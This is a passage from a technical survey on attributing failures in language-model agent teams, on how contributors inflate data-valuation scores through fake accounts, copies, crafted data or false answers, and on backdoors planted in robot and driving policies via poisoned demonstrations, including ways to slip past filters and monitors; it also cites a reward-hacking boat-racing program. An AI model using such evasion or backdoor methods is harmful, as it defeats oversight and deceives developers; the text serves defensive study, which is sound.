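Teams of language-model agents leave unusually full records, because the agents work by writing messages and calling software tools. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed tasks. For each log, human experts named the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the log $\tau$ with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, the decisive step is

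$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

The three experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes a log, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

GPT-4o then attempted the same job. When shown the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 21 per cent expected from random guessing. It found the decisive step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent expected from guessing.

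Results improved considerably in 2026. The table separates the short logs of automatically generated teams (at most ten steps) from the longer logs of a hand-built team. The GPT-4o rows are for runs without access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
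| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents the error-tracing method, which reconstructs which steps used information from which earlier ones, then looks for the correction that would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do about as well without such help. Its percentages imply that it tested only about 28 logs from the hand-built team, so one log changes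 the figures for that team by 3.6 points.

Across all 184 logs, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. Its method also traces errors through the log. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the team answered five instead of six. The retrieval was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake, so the method identified the comparison as the error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program on a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. It reports finding the exact step 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points more often than the strongest competing method on the two kinds of log.

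Accuracy can be much higher for planted errors, which might seem closer to sabotage. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the exact step of the error in 90.9 per cent of logs where researchers had inserted one, but in only 27.1 per cent of natural failures from another benchmark. The gap is partly because the natural logs were over four times as long on average and far fewer were available for training.

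But the program may also have learned to spot signs that an error had been inserted, which a saboteur's errors would not necessarily carry. It still found 86.8 per cent of planted errors when the researchers masked the content words. On logs from types of agent team not included in its training, its accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent, slightly below the 49.4 per cent achieved by always blaming the last step.

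How reliably a failure can be traced also depends on how complete the log is. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. On their own benchmark of 220 failures, restoring the missing information raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17 to 30 per cent, and rerunning the team of agents to test suspected errors raised it to 33 per cent.

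Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently from Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they hold the checker responsible, because the team could still have recovered. Under the definition in Who&When, the blame would fall on the agent that invented the fact. A saboteur who plants errors for a careless colleague to miss would therefore escape blame under Chen and colleagues' rule.

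Both rules look for a single decisive step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that small errors can add up to a large one. No single correction would then save the task, and a saboteur who spread the damage over many steps would leave no decisive error.

Combining verdicts over many logs helps in judging contributors. Zhang and colleagues' three methods got most individual steps wrong, but all three correctly identified which member of the hand-built team caused the most failures. The combined verdict is still only as fair as the individual ones, because a method that tends to blame the agent who speaks last will have that bias in every log.

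### Good conduct that looks wrong

Behaviour can distinguish between people who appear only once, but most of these methods flag unusual recordings as suspicious. This is most harmful when bad contributors are rare. For example, the nearest-neighbour metric has an AUROC of 0.86. If the scores of sound and defective demonstrations are bell-shaped with equal spread, a cutoff that caught eight of the ten defective demonstrations in a set of 1,000 would also flag about 240 sound ones.

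Those 240 would not be a random selection. They would include people with an uncommon but effective technique and people who made a mistake and recovered. Sojib and colleagues note that non-experts' recordings contain recovery strategies and situations that experts rarely get into, and that policies benefit from both. If a developer removes all 240, the trained robot may be unable to recover from its first mistake.

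Outcomes can correct some of this if the analyst compares the right games. Suppose two cooks in Coordination Ring score 20 points when they circle in the same direction and nothing when they don't. With random partners, the 70 clockwise cooks average about 14 points and the 30 anticlockwise cooks about 6, so the minority look worse on scores as well as on behaviour. EV-Clustering, which groups players by behaviour and gives each group one exchange value, would still rank the anticlockwise cooks lower. But the analyst can use the recordings to pick out games between two anticlockwise cooks, which also score 20.

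## How can a contributor inflate its own measured value?

Developers can use contribution estimates to decide whose data to keep, whom to pay and whom to ban, so contributors have a reason to inflate their own estimates. Most research on this concerns people who want to be paid more than their data is worth, but a saboteur could use the same methods to get past a filter. A contributor can manipulate the names it appears under, the data it supplies, or the answers it gives while the developer is measuring its value.

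### One contributor, two names

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two contributors, A and B, whose data is worthless separately and worth 1 together. Whoever joins second adds the whole value, and each joins second in half of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Now A divides its data between two accounts, A1 and A2, so that the model needs all three parts. The last account to join adds the whole value, and each account is last in a third of all orders. A1 and A2 get 1/3 each, so A collects 2/3. B's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody's data has changed.

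This is a false-name split, in which one contributor takes part under several identities. If $n$ contributors are all essential and one of them splits into $k$ names, its share rises from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$. The gain, meaning the new total divided by the honest one, is

$$G = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With 100 contributors, one that uses two names multiplies its payment by 1.98. Splitting a dataset between names raises the payment when pieces of data are worth more together, for example when one contributor holds two rare categories that a model has to learn to tell apart. When scores are additive, splitting doesn't change the payment, because two halves of a dataset earn exactly what the whole would.

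Burnat and Davidson use the example to prove that no payment rule can have both of these properties:

- Every reported name receives its exact Shapley value.
- No contributor can ever increase its total payment by splitting into more names.

The proof applies a rule with the first property to two sets of reported names. When the names are A and B, the rule must give A 1/2. When A's owner splits A into A1 and A2, the rule must give each of the three names 1/3, so the owner receives 2/3. Splitting increases the owner's total in this case, and one such case is enough to rule out the second property. The data in this example is always worth either 0 or 1, and adding data never lowers its value, so the conflict would remain even if the theorem were restricted to such cases.

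The theorem applies only to rules that treat every account as a separate contributor and assign exact Shapley values. A rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion if it uses information about which accounts belong together, or if it values something other than accounts.

Changing the formula gives only limited protection. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a member's marginal contributions over all groups, but it weights every group equally. In the example, A gets 1/2 before the split and 1/4 for each of its two names afterwards, so it gains nothing. With three names, A's total drops to 3/8. But Banzhaf values need not add up to the value of the data. After the two-way split they sum to only 3/4, and if the developer scales them up to pay out the full amount, each name gets 1/3 and A again receives 2/3 in total.

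### Copies of the same data

Copying data also raises a contributor's measured value, but for the opposite reason. Suppose A's data and B's data are interchangeable, so that either is enough for a perfect model. Whoever joins first adds all the value, and each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 1/2. If A submits the same data under two names, one of A's copies comes first in two thirds of the orders, so A again gets 2/3.

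Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They assume that a contributor adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it (diminishing returns), and that a second copy of a contributor adds nothing once the first is present. Under these assumptions, a contributor that copies itself once never lowers its total Shapley value and often raises it.

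In their example, a contributor adds 3 when it joins first, 2 on average when it joins after one of two others, and 1 when it joins after both. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. With two copies, only the earlier one counts. The earlier copy precedes both of the others in half of all orders, follows one of them in a third, and follows both in a sixth. The total becomes

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 = \tfrac73$$

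The extra third comes from the other two contributors' shares, because the data as a whole is worth no more than before. Further copies push the contributor's total towards 3, which is what its data adds when it joins first.

Under the Banzhaf value, adding one copy leaves the contributor's total at 2, and adding a second lowers it to 1.5. Under leave-one-out, which measures how much worse the model gets without a contributor, both copies score zero because removing either one changes nothing. Copying therefore hurts a contributor who wants to be paid, but it helps a saboteur whose score would otherwise be negative.

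### Linking the names back together

Burnat and Davidson propose valuing clusters of linked data instead of accounts. The developer links items that appear to be the same, using exact matching, a similarity measure, or records of each item's origin. One representative replaces all the copies in a cluster, so ten copies affect the model no more than one. The developer calculates Shapley values for the clusters and divides each cluster's value among the accounts that supplied it. A contributor gains nothing from extra accounts if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the contributor's accounts together keep the same share of every cluster.

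The experiment used an artificial classification task with eight contributors, each holding 60 examples. The table shows the attacker's total payment divided by the payment it receives when honest, averaged over 50 runs.

| What the attacker does | Shapley value by account | Clusters linked by similarity | Clusters linked by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its data cleanly among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
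| Duplicates data across names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Spoils some of its own labels | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Clustering removes the gain from copying but not the gain from clean splits, because two accounts that each hold a different half of a dataset have no items in common for the similarity measure to link. At a looser threshold, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84, as the method began to merge the data of unrelated contributors.

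False links generally do harm. When the researchers deliberately added wrong links at a rate of 40 per cent and divided each cluster's value equally among its accounts, the gain reached 2.46, worse than with no defence. Equal division rewards extra names. Someone who shares a cluster with one honest contributor gets half its value under one name and three quarters under three. Dividing the value according to how many distinct items each account supplied cut the damage by more than half.

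The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. For photographs, the defence worked when items had to be at least 0.90 similar to count as copies. For news articles, it worked only with a threshold of 0.90 or below, because the researchers' near-copies typically had a similarity of about 0.92 and many of them counted as new material under a higher threshold.

To catch clean splits, a developer needs evidence about people, such as identity checks or shared payment details. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that distributed systems cannot prevent multiple identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. Charging a fee for each extra name uses money as the scarce resource. In the example with A and B, the second name raises A's share by 1/6 of the total value and the third by 1/12, so a fee of 1/10 of the total value would make A stop at two names. The fee may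 not deter a saboteur who isn't trying to make money.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) deals with clean splits in another way. It calls them shell company attacks, after the firms that businesses set up to hide ownership. As Burnat and Davidson describe it, the method calculates a Shapley value for each data item and pays each group the sum for its items. Moving items between a group's accounts then doesn't change the group's total. If A holds two essential items and B holds one, each item is worth 1/3, and A gets the larger payment, 2/3, whether or not it splits. This works only if the set of items is fixed, so copying remains a problem. Burnat and Davidson suggest clustering the copies first and then adding up values by owner.

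### Data made to score well

A contributor can also inflate its value under a single name by altering the data it supplies. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this. In its setup, a developer regularly updates a model and, for each test example, pays the owners of the 100 most influential training items. The attacker can make only small changes to real data.

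Such an attacker can exploit influence scores because they tend to be large for unusual items. An item's influence is proportional to its gradient, which tends to be large when the model fits the item badly. Wang and colleagues made ordinary images slightly unusual for the model through changes that people would hardly notice. In the most successful case, an attacker that supplied 100 of 11,000 images raised its share of the payments from 0.98 to 6.31 per cent.

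Across five settings, this attack raised payments to between 185 and 643 per cent of their original level. A second attack, which relied on knowing what kind of data the developer used, raised them to between 206 and 456 per cent. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so a contributor is unlikely to inflate its payments this way by accident. Both attacks depend on most of the training data staying the same between updates, because the attacker learns from the previous version of the model.

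In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a client with poor data can submit a prediction of how the shared model will change instead of an update learned from its own data. Many scoring methods give high scores to clients whose updates resemble the combined update, so an accurate prediction scores well.

In the settings where some clients held more image categories than others, the lowest-ranked of ten clients often rose to first or second place. The finished model's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the best result without the attack, and was sometimes slightly higher because the client's poor data no longer affected it. Five defences designed to find malicious clients did worse than picking a client at random. Four of them look for changes unlike everyone else's and the fifth looks for changes that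 are suspiciously alike, but the forecasts fit neither description.

### When the attacker improves the model

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied a client that, unlike the one in *ACE*, contributes something of its own. Ten clients each held about 3,000 images covering only some of the categories. The lowest-ranked client added a small number of computer-generated images from categories it lacked, chosen so that their effect on the model was consistent with the general direction of training.

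Across nine settings, which combined three image datasets with three network architectures, the client's largest rise in rank was from tenth place to second. In that setting, its share of the credit rose from 5.5 to 16.8 per cent, while the model's accuracy rose from 76.75 to 77.59 per cent.

| Images | Network | Rank after the attack | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
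| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | ResNet-18 | 2 | 76.75% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 6 | 70.12% | 77.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 4 | 71.57% | 69.66% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet-18 | 6 | 73.11% | 72.23% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 64.45% | 60.07% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 5 | 73.19% | 69.62% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 6 | 84.11% | 81.20% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 75.67% | 77.74% |
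| SVHN | VGG16 | 6 | 83.52% | 81.13% |

A contributor who really improves the model is not clearly cheating. If the generated images fill a gap that nobody else's data covers, a Shapley value ought to reward them. In the first row, the developer gets a slightly better model and could complain only that the client passed off generated images as its own data. That complaint can still be serious. Gao and colleagues give the example of hospitals paid according to how much each helps a shared model to recognise rare conditions. Such a scheme is meant to pay for real patients' records, and invented ones may raise a test score without teaching the model anything true about the disease.

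The client is harder to defend given the results in the full table. Its rank improved in all nine settings, but accuracy rose in only three and fell in six, by between 0.9 and 4.4 points. The client's rank also didn't reflect how much the model benefited. When accuracy improved most, by about 7 points, the client rose only to sixth place, yet it reached fourth in a setting where the model got worse. Some of these differences may be noise from training.

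In another experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of generated data from a quarter of the usual level to four times that level. As the amount increased, the client's measured value rose steadily but accuracy barely changed, so the client received more credit for almost the same benefit. Because the shares add up to one, the other clients' combined share fell. Clients that already ranked near the top gained little, so the method mainly helps those whose honest data the developer would value least.

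The researchers also tried a standard filter that removes changes far from most clients' changes. In the three settings they tested, the attacker made up at most 2 per cent of the clients the filter flagged, and the filter caught it in at most 2 per cent of rounds. Choosing one client at random would achieve 10 per cent on both measures. The filter is designed to catch changes that pull the model off course, which the attacker had deliberately avoided making.

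If the goal is to find saboteurs, a high score in the first row of the table may be correct, since the client did no harm. But a client could earn a good reputation this way and use it to protect something worse, such as a backdoor.

### False answers during valuation

Calculating a Shapley value means retraining the model on many subsets of the data. When clients keep their data to themselves, the server has to ask them to take part in these extra runs, and it cannot check that they use the data they are supposed to. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* how a dishonest client could exploit this to inflate its measured value.

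Suppose the finished model is 90 per cent accurate, and would be 88 per cent accurate without one block of the client's data. The block's true leave-one-out value is 2 points. The server measures this value by retraining the model without the block. If the client spoils the rest of its data for that run only, accuracy might fall to 60 per cent, and the block would appear to be worth 30 points. The finished model is still 90 per cent accurate, because the client behaved honestly when that model was trained.

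The same idea works for the Shapley value, because any such measure is a weighted sum of the accuracies of all the retrained models:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\, v(S)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on subset $S$, and $\beta_i(S)$ is the weight of this performance in client $i$'s value. The client's value increases when performance improves in runs with a positive weight or worsens in runs with a negative weight.

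Zheng and colleagues tested this with three clients in three kinds of federated learning. The attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106, 139 and 210 per cent. Shapley values add up to a fixed total, so the other two clients lost what the attacker gained, and in the third case their combined value fell below zero. Leave-one-out values were far easier to inflate, and in one setting the attacker's rose to more than 500 times its value when honest. The false values also led the server to choose worse data. When it kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, accuracy in one setting was 89.9 per cent with honest clients and 83.5 per cent under attack.

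Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each client's total value only from runs in which clients take part with all their data or stay out. Better performance in any run that includes the client raises its value. A second Shapley calculation then divides the client's total among its blocks. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in the experiments. This follows from the design, because the attack acts only in runs that use part of a client's data, and Truth-Shapley doesn't use those runs to set the client's total.

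Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty is a client's best strategy under Truth-Shapley if each client believes that the data it used to train the finished model is the best it could supply. A client trying to earn money would normally meet this condition, but a saboteur wouldn't, so the guarantee doesn't cover saboteurs. Someone who trained the shared model on harmful data and has clean data in reserve could supply the clean data during valuation and receive a good score for it.

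Truth-Shapley also gives up some of the Shapley value's fairness, because it guarantees equal values for equally useful blocks only when they belong to the same client. And since it gives each client an exact Shapley value, Burnat and Davidson's theorem applies to it, so a client could gain by splitting into several names. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* resists splits, but it adds up the values of separate items, and those values depend on partial runs. The choice between the two defences depends on who holds the data. A developer who holds all of it can run every calculation without asking the contributors, and mainly has to worry about names and copies. A server whose clients keep their own data also has to worry about false answers.

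The party that trains the model can also falsify the influence scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, kept the training data fixed and adjusted the trained model to make a chosen item the most influential. On three image datasets, this worked for 64 to 88 per cent of chosen items when accuracy fell by at most 3 points, and for up to 94 per cent when it fell by 5.4 points. A contributor would need the trainer's help to do this. The attack matters to anyone who receives influence scores from a company and cannot repeat the training.

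### What carries over to recordings of teams

None of these experiments used recordings of groups acting together, so we can only infer how far they apply to exchange values. Copying is probably the least useful method, because someone has to play each cooking game unless contributors upload their own recordings, which they could easily duplicate.

Opening new accounts would be more useful. In the earlier pool with Ann, Ben and Cleo, Sam had an exchange value of −10. Suppose he opens a second account, and each of his accounts plays once with each honest cook. Games with the first account still average 0, but the games without it now include three that Sam spoiled with the second, so they average 5 instead of 10. Each account's estimated exchange value is therefore −5. A fixed cut-off at −8, which would have caught Sam when he had one account, now misses both. Both accounts still correctly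 rank at the bottom, but a rule that drops only the worst contributor would leave one of them in.

Using extra accounts also leaves less evidence against each one. With a spread of 20 points from game to game, a value of −10 is unmistakable after 160 games. If Sam divides those games among ten accounts, each has only 16, and some honest newcomers would look nearly as bad. Franzmeyer and colleagues' method groups players who act alike, so it might group Sam's accounts together, much as Burnat and Davidson's clusters group copied data.

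Choosing partners could do more damage than either. Groups that form non-randomly bias the estimates even when nobody intends it, and a saboteur with an accomplice can create the bias on purpose. Suppose Sam and his friend Tess cook well together and obstruct everyone else, and the log contains these games:

| Pair | Games | Score in each |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest cooks | 3 | 10 |
| An honest cook with Sam or Tess | 6 | 0 |
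| Sam with Tess | 9 | 10 |

Sam's games average 7.5 points and the games without him average 5, so his estimated exchange value is +2.5. Tess's is the same. Ann's games average 5 and the games without her average 7.1, so hers is −2.1, as are Ben's and Cleo's. A rule that keeps only contributors with values above zero would train the model on the two saboteurs' data and discard the data from all three honest cooks. Regression on membership also ranks the saboteurs above the honest cooks, with estimates of 4 points each for Sam and Tess and 2 each for the others, because it assumes that each person has the same effect on every partner.

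Giving every pair equal weight restores the correct order, with scores of −2.5 for Sam and Tess and +1.7 for the others. Assigning partners at random would do the same on average. Neither method shows that Sam and Tess meant harm, however, because two honest cooks who circle the kitchen anticlockwise, in a pool where everyone else goes clockwise, would produce the same pattern of scores.

A saboteur who behaves well in most games is the closest parallel to the client that Gao and colleagues studied. The earlier saboteur, who did harm in one game out of ten, looked like a slightly weak cook, but a more skilled one could look like the best in the pool. Someone who adds 10 points in each of nine games and takes away 20 in the tenth adds 7 on average. In a pool with three honest cooks who each add 5, this person has the highest exchange value, +2. That value is correct, because teams do score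 more on average with this person than without.

Unlike opening an extra account, this strategy requires real skill and a great deal of useful work from the saboteur. A developer who paid by exchange value would get fair value on average, but one who trained a model to imitate the records would also teach it whatever happened in the bad games. The developer could rarely identify those games from scores alone, because they fall only 30 points below the saboteur's usual level and the standard deviation between games is 40 points.

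## Which sabotage leaves the observed outcomes unchanged?

Some kinds of sabotage leave the observed scores exactly as they would have been without it. A saboteur who spoils one game in ten, by contrast, lowers the scores of those games, so the harm is in the log even if it is hard to find. Sabotage that leaves scores unchanged is also worse than having two members who always play together, because there the analyst can at least see that something is wrong.

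### Why no test on scores can work

Let $x$ stand for everything an outcome-only analyst has, namely the scores and the list of who took part. A test is any rule that looks at $x$ and flags a particular contributor with some probability $\phi(x)$. If the contributor is innocent, record $x$ occurs with probability $P_0(x)$, and if the contributor is a saboteur, it occurs with probability $P_1(x)$. The chances of a flag are then

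$$\text{false alarm} = \sum_x \phi(x)\,P_0(x), \qquad \text{catch} = \sum_x \phi(x)\,P_1(x)$$

If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the same for every possible record, the two sums are identical, so a test that flags 5 per cent of innocent contributors also flags 5 per cent of saboteurs. Catching every saboteur would require flagging everyone. The argument holds for any $\phi$, so it covers exchange values, regression on membership and any future method that uses the same data.

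More games of the same kind don't help identify saboteurs. If games are independent and each has the same distribution of scores whether or not the cook is a saboteur, then a log of a million games does too. An analyst who starts out believing that 25 of 100 cooks are saboteurs should still give each cook a 25 per cent chance of being one after reading the log.

Often the two distributions are close but not identical. If the probability of any set of records differs by at most $d$ between them, the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most $d$.

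### A trigger that the tests never include

Backdoors come closest to leaving the observed outcomes exactly unchanged. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a car-racing game in which a policy sees a picture of the track and chooses among five actions, such as turning left or pressing the gas. In recordings of a skilled program, they added a red square, 3 pixels by 3, to some of the pictures in which it pressed the gas, but changed none of the actions. The recorded drives therefore kept their original scores, and nobody could identify the edited ones by outcome.

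The edits covered 5 per cent of the gas pictures, or 2.31 per cent of the dataset. A policy cloned from this data scored 838.99 on average and one cloned from clean data scored 841.28, a gap of about one standard error. But when the red square appeared, the poisoned policy pressed the gas 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the clean one. The average score stayed roughly level until the researchers had edited 70 to 80 per cent of the gas pictures.

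The damage depended on timing. In another test, the attacker could show the square for 100 time steps per drive. Showing it at random moments lowered the average only from 833 to 795, because pressing the gas on a straight road does little harm. When the attacker waited until the policy was almost certain of some other action, such as at a sharp bend, the average fell to −4,732. So even a developer who tested with the right trigger at random moments might see only a slightly worse driver.

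Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, also tested a backdoor on real robots. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, for two commercial arms that sorted screws or packed parts. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object lying away from the task, and the sabotage was to drop a part while lifting it. Across both arms and both tasks, the poisoned policies succeeded in 37 of 40 trials without the trigger and dropped the part in 36 of 40 trials with it.

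Suppose such an object turns up by chance in one episode out of 10,000. The probability that 500 test trials include it at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the policy behaves normally otherwise, this is also the limit on $d$. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would then catch the backdoor at most about 10 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once takes about 30,000 trials, and the developer would still have to recognise what had happened. A robot that normally succeeds nine times in ten fails about 50 times in 500 trials, so one more dropped screw would not stand out. If the saboteur chooses an object that never appears by chance and brings it in after deployment, testing under ordinary conditions cannot reveal the backdoor.

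In a team, the trigger can be the way another player moves. *BLAST* (2025) plants such a backdoor in one member of a cooperative team by altering the rewards that member learns from. The team performs almost normally until the movement pattern appears, and then that member can make the whole team fail. A log of games with ordinary partners would contain no sign of the backdoor.

### What else could expose a backdoor

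Someone who inspects the recordings has a better chance of detecting sabotage. In Bühler and Schutera (2026), *!Imperio, smolVLA*, three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones made a robot arm freeze whenever its instructions contained the made-up word "!Imperio". Without the word, its success rate stayed at about 50 per cent. Each poisoned episode repeated one still picture for its full length, paired with one fixed arm position. Anyone who watched these episodes would notice, and checking whether the brick had reached its target would also reveal the problem.

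A careful saboteur can leave much less evidence. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a standard model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. They argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from the data's ordinary features.

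Each common assumption gives an attacker a way round it:

- Some defences assume that poisoned examples look different inside the trained model, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat does not.
- A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, which fails if their labels are correct.

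Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which an extra example changes the model most. If a stronger feature existed, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one. The strongest feature is a sensible place to start looking, but it may not be a trigger.

Published success rates for such defences warrant some caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on two small sets of simple images. Under 5 per cent acted on the data before training, when a developer could still refuse a contribution. When the reviewers reran a selection of defences on harder data, performance varied widely and often dropped.

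A developer can check where data came from without having to recognise the trigger. Comparing a file with the original recording would reveal the red squares that Kalra and colleagues added, but it would not help against a demonstrator who placed an odd object on the bench while recording. Records of origin are still useful in that case, because once the developer discovers a trigger, they can find everything else the same person supplied. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker could poison 1 per cent of a shared collection of 22,900 robot episodes with about 230 episodes, without recording anything new, though they don't know whether the attack would work at that scale.

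A developer can also vary the test conditions, for example by putting different objects on the bench or rewording the instructions. The developer doesn't have to reproduce the trigger exactly. Bühler and Schutera always put their trigger word at the front of the instruction during training, yet it worked just as well in the middle or at the end. But a failure under strange conditions doesn't prove sabotage. Their clean model also did worse with the unfamiliar word, succeeding only 27.8 per cent of the time, so the right comparison is with a model trained on trusted data.

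Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the trigger instead of finding the saboteur. Their defence identifies the parts of the camera image that matter for the task, then paints over anything else that attracts the policy's attention. With the trigger present, the arm completed the sorting task in all five trials with this defence, and in none when the policy was retrained on a little clean data instead. Five trials is a small sample, and the method assumes that the trigger is in the background, so it would miss a mark on the screw itself or a spoken phrase.

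Another source of evidence is the policy's own behaviour. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, point out that rewards can look normal even while a backdoor is active, and look at action probabilities instead. At each time step $t$ they calculate

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the policy gives to action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. They report that backdoors shift these values even when the trigger is absent. The shift has no fixed direction, however. In a single-player game the poisoned policies' values were more spread out than a clean policy's, and in a competitive game they were more tightly bunched. The method also needs clean runs to compare with, and a saboteur who knew the formula might be able to keep the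 shift small.

*TMT* (2026) monitors a robot policy's internal activity while it works. On tasks not used to fit the detector, it caught 100, 83.4 and 73.6 per cent of triggered runs for three kinds of backdoor, with false alarms on 0.6, 8.6 and 0 per cent of normal runs. At these rates, if the second trigger appeared in one run out of 10,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one. The part of the network to monitor is also chosen after a first confirmed incident on a familiar task, so the trigger must already have appeared once.

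Inspecting a finished model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor so that the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. That attacker controls the training, which a contributor of demonstrations does not.

### Harm that the score does not count

In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored highly while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the case to show how far an observed reward can be from what the designers wanted. Nobody intended sabotage, but if recordings of that program entered a training set, a filter based on points would rank it among the best demonstrators.

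A saboteur can exploit the same gap deliberately. Suppose the developer cares about $s + h$, where $s$ is the measured score and $h$ is everything else. An estimate calculated only from $s$ does not depend on $h$. For example, a cook in a real kitchen who never washes their hands but serves as many soups as anyone has the exchange value of a good cook, because that value correctly measures the soups but leaves out hygiene.

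The gap also appears in measures that look more thorough than a final score. When Bühler and Schutera poisoned only one episode, a measure of how closely their robot's movements matched good recordings was 0.94 both with and without the trigger word. But with the trigger word, the robot completed the task only 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for the clean model given the same word. Zhang and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in factories, where safety systems check a robot's joint positions and forces, so a robot can put a battery in backwards without exceeding any limit.

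In both cases a second score would reveal the harm if it measured the right thing. The developer has an advantage because they can choose what to check after the contributor has handed over the recordings. If the developer examines a random sample for hygiene, damage or anything else not announced in advance, it is risky for a saboteur to rely on a particular harm going unmeasured.

### Scores that someone has changed

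The third possibility is that the harm does affect the true score but the log contains a different number. Take two honest cooks and two obstructive ones, and suppose someone swaps the best and worst results:

| Pair | Soups served | Soups recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest cooks | 3 | 0 |
| One of each (four pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| Two obstructive cooks | 0 | 3 |

The true scores give each honest cook an exchange value of +1 and each obstructive cook −1. The recorded scores reverse the signs. The altered log is the same one an honest scorekeeper would have written if the other two cooks had been the obstructive ones. Behaviour cloning alone ignores scores, so the alteration would not affect it, but EV2BC uses exchange values to choose whom to clone and would copy only the two obstructive cooks.

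Research on such attacks goes further than misjudging contributors. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an outsider who can edit the rewards in a log before several agents learn from it. The attacker picks a target action $\pi_i$ for each agent $i$ and changes the rewards until

$$R_i(\pi_i, a_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

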